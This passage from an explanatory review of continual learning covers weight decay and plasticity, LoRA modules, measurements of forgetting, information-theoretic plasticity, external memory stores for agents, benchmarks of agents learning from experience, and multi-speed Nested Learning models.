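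Stronger decay can also reduce stability. After fine-tuning, the more plastic models still tended to score higher on the general tests, but some had lost more of their original accuracy than the less plastic ones. A developer who cares only about the final scores would accept the larger loss.

The reason weight decay helps is less clear. The more strongly decayed models memorised less of their training text, and a simple classifier could more easily read the topic or mood of a text from their internal signals. Both differences might make a model easier to adapt, but Han and colleagues present them as correlations. Another possible explanation is that, with layer normalisation, smaller weights mean a higher effective learning rate, which on Rofin and colleagues' account should leave the model in a less steep valley. The weight decay experiments did not measure steepness, so this is a guess.

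The experiments also don't show whether stronger weight decay would have kept OLMo-1B from becoming harder to fine-tune. Their longest runs used 140 training tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B peaked at roughly 2,000. The best decay for fine-tuning fell from 1.0 at 20 tokens per weight to 0.3 at 140. Han and colleagues think it may fall further with longer training, and that for very large or heavily trained models, a lower pre-training loss may be worth more than the extra plasticity.

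## Language models and agents that must keep learning after release

Fine-tuning is usually the last time a language model's weights change. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), companies usually train a model offline and deploy it as a frozen checkpoint. Freezing the weights preserves everything the model knows and lets engineers test exactly the version that people will use, but it also prevents the weights from learning from use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones.

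Developers make up for this by releasing new versions, attaching small trainable modules to old ones, or leaving the weights alone and changing what the model reads.

### New versions and added modules

Jiang and colleagues describe commercial language models as families of versions. A general model comes first, then models tuned for a field such as medicine or coding, then models for particular products. A new general version may continue training from the old weights or start afresh and reuse only the old data and methods.

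If a company's medical model is built on an old general model, the company can keep updating it and retain the medical training, but it cannot get past the old model's limits. If it switches to a new general model, it has to pay to repeat the medical training. Jiang and colleagues also list loss of plasticity under repeated updates as one of the main challenges. They recommend gated updates to the whole model, in which developers release a new version only after it passes tests for lost abilities and keep the previous version ready to restore.

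Added modules are cheaper. The commonest kind is LoRA, which leaves a layer's table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

effective weights = W + A × B

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, while A with 8 columns and B with 8 rows together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Only A and B are trained, and removing them restores the original model exactly. Engineers can also give each task its own A and B, but then something has to pick the right pair for each input, as with weight masks. If all tasks share one pair, training on later tasks can overwrite the weights learned for earlier ones.

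### Where the forgetting happens

Repeated updates can make a model give wrong answers to old questions without erasing what it learned earlier. The post-office network, for example, can be divided into lower layers, which turn an envelope into a list of features, and an output layer, which turns those features into an answer. After training on German mail, American 7s might still have features quite unlike those of American 1s, even though the output layer now labels the 7s as 1s. The network would misread every American 7, but a new output layer could correct the errors.

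Kim and colleagues tested for this in language models that learned 5 to 15 classification tasks in turn, such as sorting news by topic or customers' questions by intent. After each task they scored the model in three places:

- **The trained output layer** gives the answers that a user would see.
- **A fresh probe** is a new output layer, trained on the frozen features. Its score shows how much information someone could still recover. (The Vietnamese probe in the last section trained a copy of the whole model.)
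- **The separability of the features** needs no output layer. A clustering program groups the inputs by their features, and the researchers check how well the groups match the true categories.

Backward transfer at the trained output layer averaged −86.7 points in the text-generating models under plain sequential training. When measured with a newly trained probe, it stayed close to zero for most models and methods. The separability scores fell between the two, so the features had changed, though much less than one would infer from the models' answers.

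The relation between stability and plasticity also depended on where they measured it. The table gives the correlation between backward and forward transfer, where −1 means that more of one always goes with less of the other:

| Place of measurement | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained output layer | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| Fresh probe | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Separability of features | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

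The correlation was negative in all 150 configurations in the last row (10 models, five clustering methods and three ways of scoring the clusters). The configurations reuse the same models and tasks, so they are not independent tests.

Part of the relation is also arithmetic, because the two measures share a score, as in the post-office example. If a task's scores before learning, just after learning and at the end vary independently and by the same amount, the two measures have a correlation of −0.5 even without a trade-off. The average of −0.74 is stronger than that, but the correlations in the weakest configurations are not. The other two rows share the same overlap, but they are a poor control because the size of its effect depends on how much the score just after learning varies. Kim and colleagues accordingly don't treat the result as proof of a universal trade-off. Still, the correlation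 persisted in 27 further tests that used no clustering. A simple method that assigns each input to the category with the nearest average gave a correlation of −0.87.

The researchers then froze the features of models that had finished the whole sequence and retrained only the output layer. A model trained on all the tasks together scored 96.4 percent.

| Method | Ordinary test | Output layer retrained | Share of the gap recovered |
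|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 11.1 | 74.7 | 74.6% |
| L2KD (distillation) | 40.7 | 95.6 | 98.5% |
| LAMOL-KD (generated replay and distillation) | 40.6 | 94.1 | 96.0% |
| PCLL (generated replay) | 41.6 | 94.5 | 96.6% |

Replay and distillation had therefore preserved nearly everything in the features, even though the models answered most questions incorrectly. Plain training had damaged the features unevenly. The retrained model was still about 44 points short on one set of tasks about relations between names in a sentence, but hardly short at all on another set of the same type.

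These are upper estimates of what an engineer could recover, because the researchers retrained the output layer for each task just before testing on that task. In a more realistic version, they retrained the layer once, using roughly one stored example per category. This raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points across four tests on a model with about a billion weights.

Measurements of new learning can be misleading in the same way. On the relation tasks, the measured gain from learning a task dropped by 30 to 40 points once the output layer was properly aligned both before and after learning. Much of the apparent learning was attaching new labels to features the model already had.

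On a set of bank customers' questions, the model's features lost less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (a backward transfer of −1.91 against −3.71), but they also gained less than half as much from new tasks (2.70 against 6.06). Both methods forgot more than 82 points at the output layer, so a user would not have seen this trade-off.

### Can a model with frozen weights be plastic?

If the weights never change, it may seem that the model has no plasticity. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a definition under which it can have plenty. They define an agent's plasticity by its behaviour, as the information that flows from its observations to its actions. Over a series of steps, this is the sum of

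I(observations so far ; next action | earlier actions)

where I(x ; y | z) is how many bits x reveals about y to someone who already knows z. The agent's plasticity is the highest total it reaches in any of the environments under consideration.

Suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss at every step and then presses one of two buttons. If the button always matches the toss, each press carries one bit of information about the toss. If it matches 75 percent of the time, each press carries 0.19 bits. If the agent always presses the same button, or alternates between the two, its presses carry no information because the earlier ones already reveal the next.

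A language model with frozen weights resembles the first agent. Its observations are the text it reads, and its actions are the text it writes. If a user says at the start of a conversation that a customer's name is Ada, the model can write "Ada" ten paragraphs later. It would have written something else if the user had given another name, so information has flowed from observation to action, and the model's plasticity is above zero.

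Abel and colleagues point out that one could instead measure how much observations change an agent's internal state or parameters. By that measure, frozen weights have no plasticity, though the model's behaviour can still be plastic. A claim about a frozen model's plasticity therefore has to specify whether it refers to behaviour or weights.

Empowerment is the information flowing the other way, from an agent's actions to its later observations. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can reach more places. In Abel and colleagues' framework, agent and environment are the same kind of mathematical object, each turning a history of signals into a next signal, so an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's power to influence her, and vice versa.

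Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment trade off against each other. Over any given period, their sum cannot exceed a limit set by the period's length and the number of possible signals. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can get new information from the light but can't control it. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so the light gives the mouse no new information. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control and gets some new information. The limit still allows an agent to have high plasticity now and high empowerment later.

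This tension is separate from the stability-plasticity dilemma. An agent that copies each coin toss is as plastic as possible, yet remembers only the last toss. The definition also counts any reaction to an observation as plasticity, whether or not the agent has learned from it. In an environment with no randomness, plasticity is zero under this definition, even for an agent that learns its way around a maze, because its observations could not have been different.

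The measure lets a researcher choose one period for the observations and another for the actions. For example, a researcher could measure how much an agent's observations from its first week still influence its actions in its tenth, which comes close to measuring stability. Abel and colleagues think their framework leads to a natural definition of stability, but they leave a full account of the dilemma to later work.

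### Moving the memory outside the model

A frozen model can use new information only if it fits in the context window, the text the model can read at once. To let earlier conversations influence later answers, developers store notes outside the weights and use a program to select some of them for the prompt. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, give the example of a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. Engineers can also read, correct or delete a single note, which is very hard to do with a fact spread across millions of weights.

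The store of notes can grow without overwriting anything, but it doesn't fully escape the dilemma because the prompt has room for only a few notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls it "functional forgetting" when a note is still in the store but ranks too low for the program to retrieve it.

Suppose a shop's agent saves a note after every refund, and for each new request the program retrieves the five most similar notes. Until June, refunds above 50 euros needed a manager's approval. Then the limit rises to 100. The store already has 40 notes that follow the old limit. If all the refund notes match a request equally well, the program draws five at random:

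| Notes saved since the change | Outdated notes among the five, on average | Chance that all five are outdated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 31% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 160 | 1 | 0.03% |

After m new notes, the outdated share is 40/(40+m), the same formula as for the ordinary average in the cold store. The agent adjusts more slowly the more notes it has already saved.

The program could instead pick the five newest refund notes, and all five would be current after five refunds. But if the store also had a single note from March about customs forms for Swiss customers, the agent would lose access to it within five refunds.

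Ranking by similarity keeps this note retrievable only while the store is small. Suppose 2 percent of ordinary refund notes score higher than the Swiss note for similarity to a new Swiss request. With 100 ordinary notes, about two rank ahead of it, so it is among the five retrieved. With 1,000, about 20 rank ahead of it, so it is not retrieved, and the agent has forgotten the Swiss rule although the note is still stored. Saving only one refund in ten would keep the Swiss note in the top five for longer, but the agent would then need 100 refunds to collect ten notes about the new limit.

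Replacing the outdated notes would solve the first problem, but the agent must first recognise that they are outdated, and a mistaken replacement destroys a correct record. Ding and colleagues warn that summarising notes to save space can also delete the exact date or identifier that a later task needs.

### What happens when an agent changes tasks

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested this in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* with a frozen language model and a growing memory store. In one simulated household, task A was to put an object somewhere and task B was to put a clean object somewhere. The agent attempted 200 examples of each task, saved its experience and then attempted 100 new examples as a test.

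When the model saved full records of its actions, it scored 80.5 percent on B after practising only B, but 71 percent after practising A first. The records from A described taking an object and putting it down, with no washing in between. The loss was concentrated in examples that the model could not solve without memory, where its success rate dropped by 26 points. When the model instead condensed each attempt into a few general tips, practising A first raised its score on B from 65.5 to 72 percent. Full records worked much better than tips within one task, but that advantage disappeared when the task changed.

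In a second environment, a grid world, A mixed several kinds of instruction and B was always to find an object. This time the agent always saved tips, and the researchers varied how it stored and retrieved them. The table gives success rates in percent, calculated from the paper's results:

| Storage of tips | A, just after learning A | A, after learning B too | B, learned alone | B, learned after A |
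|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70 | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| One bundle per attempt | 65.5 | 65.5 | 46 | 55 |
| Each tip separate | 75.5 | 65.5 | 32 | 47 |
| Each tip separate, new search every four steps | 70 | 73 | 48 | 45.5 |

Hu and colleagues regard the third row as the clearest case of the dilemma, since experience with A raised performance on B by 15 points, and learning B then lowered performance on A by 10 points. Performance on A fell because training on B filled the store with nearly identical tips about searching the grid, which displaced the tips for A.

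The 15-point gain is less impressive because it starts from 32 percent, far below the score without any memory. After both tasks, the agent with separate tips scored worse than the agent with no memory on A and slightly worse on B. The results show how much harm a badly organised store can do, but they are weak evidence that adapting well to a new task requires forgetting the old one. Each score comes from two runs of 100 test examples, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

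One remedy is to keep separate instructions for each family of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired computer code in 12 rounds, with several families of problem recurring. The agent proposed reusable instructions, the program tested each one before accepting it, and later tasks could retrieve only instructions from their own family. With the same accepted instructions, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 compared with one shared store. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the gain was 0.063 over a shared store and 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared store did slightly worse than no updating. The remedy combines a gate with separate storage, much like ART, and it depends on knowing which family a task belongs to.

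Memory has helped more in other tests. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of tasks, and every memory set-up did better than no memory. But adding a specialised memory system to the agent software's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### Testing whether agents improve with experience

A strong model can do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. To detect learning, a benchmark needs to use tasks on which earlier experience helps and compare the agent with the same agent starting fresh on each task.

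In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks, designed so that partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. They compared these with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. They also built a memory system, MemProbe, that saves past interactions, general lessons and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable experience.

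The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well agents used new experience. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A test with unrelated tasks could therefore make a good memory design look useless, and a test with closely related tasks could hide the harm it does on other tasks.

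*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains expert-checked tasks in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so the agent has to discard part of what it has learned.

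Another task tests memory more directly. The agent reads 90 radio scans and must report which channels have an owner, including those that are silent at the moment. An agent that looks only at the current scan will miss the silent channels.

The main measure is the normalised gain:

gain = (reward with experience − reward when starting fresh) / (maximum reward − reward when starting fresh)

If an agent earns 0.2 when it starts fresh and 0.5 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. Some of the results, with 95 percent intervals:

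| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
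| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than using systems built to manage memory. This holds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-5.4 the Mem0 system did just as well. The tasks also favour keeping the whole history, because much of the history from a few dozen problems fits in the prompt, which would not be true after months of work. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the absolute scores probably understate what newer models can do.

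They also split the gain into "stability", the gain on the first problem after a change of conditions, and "plasticity", the gain on later problems under the same conditions. Notes gave the most stable learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while adaptation was fastest with the whole history and with Claude Code. Stability was almost zero for ACE and for GPT-5.4 with the whole history. But this measure of stability tests whether old knowledge gives a head start in new conditions. Testing whether a system keeps an old ability would require returning it to the old conditions.

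Agents also often held on to early mistakes after feedback showed they were wrong. Nikishin and colleagues found the same tendency in game-playing agents, where early experience had shaped the weights. The weights of the agents here never changed, so the cause must be what they kept in their history or notes and how they used it.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on a series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic, with 30 minutes for each. The agents either kept their files and conversation from one problem to the next or started afresh. After a quarter of the time, those that kept them led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

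The early lead partly reflects the scoring, which gives an agent zero until it submits a working solution. With experience, two of the agents produced their first solution about nine minutes sooner. That helps when time is short, but it doesn't mean the agents had learned to solve the problems better. Relevant lessons from earlier problems changed how agents began and searched but didn't consistently improve their final results. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, found more general improvement from working through tasks in order, though the gain varied widely between models and fields.

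### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues at Google want a model's weights to keep learning during use. In their view, a transformer's attention layers respond to every new token, its other weights never change after training, and no part works at a speed in between that could turn a recent experience into a lasting memory.

Nested Learning treats a model as a set of learning processes, each with its own data and update rate. It therefore proposes a continuum memory system, which replaces one block of fixed weights with several that update at different intervals. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow blocks retain longer-lasting knowledge.

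Two running averages from the cold store show the idea. Five readings after the 10-degree jump, the average with α = 0.5 has nearly caught up, while the one with α = 0.05 has moved only 2.3 degrees from the old temperature. If the door now closes, a program that can use both averages recovers the old value much faster than one that has only the fast average. Behrouz and colleagues similarly argue that a model with parts that learn at different speeds can partly recover knowledge that its fast parts have lost. The fast-and-slow learners described earlier work on the same principle, but with two networks instead of one model.

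Their model, HOPE, combines such a memory with a component that learns how to update itself. They also propose a version of gradient descent in which each step depends on the current weights as well as the input, so the method does not have to assume that examples are independent. They tested HOPE on learning a new language, adding new classes, answering questions about new texts and handling long documents, and report promising results. They present the model as a proof of concept, and the results would have to hold in models of commercial size before companies could rely on it.

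Behrouz and colleagues also model only part of what the brain seems to do with memories. They model how a memory is stabilised during or soon after an experience, but not the later replay of that experience in sleep. The slow blocks also have limited capacity, like FAME's meta learner.

Weights that rewrite themselves can also become mathematically unstable, meaning that small differences grow from one update to the next. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the approach to images, limits the size of each update and proves that differences then cannot grow. This limit keeps the calculation stable but doesn't guarantee that the model remembers anything in particular.

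A model that learns during use is also no longer the version its developer tested. An engineer can delete a bad note from an external store or remove a faulty LoRA module, but a mistake stored in the model's main weights is much harder to find and undo. The release tests that Jiang and colleagues recommend would therefore have to continue for as long as the model is in use.
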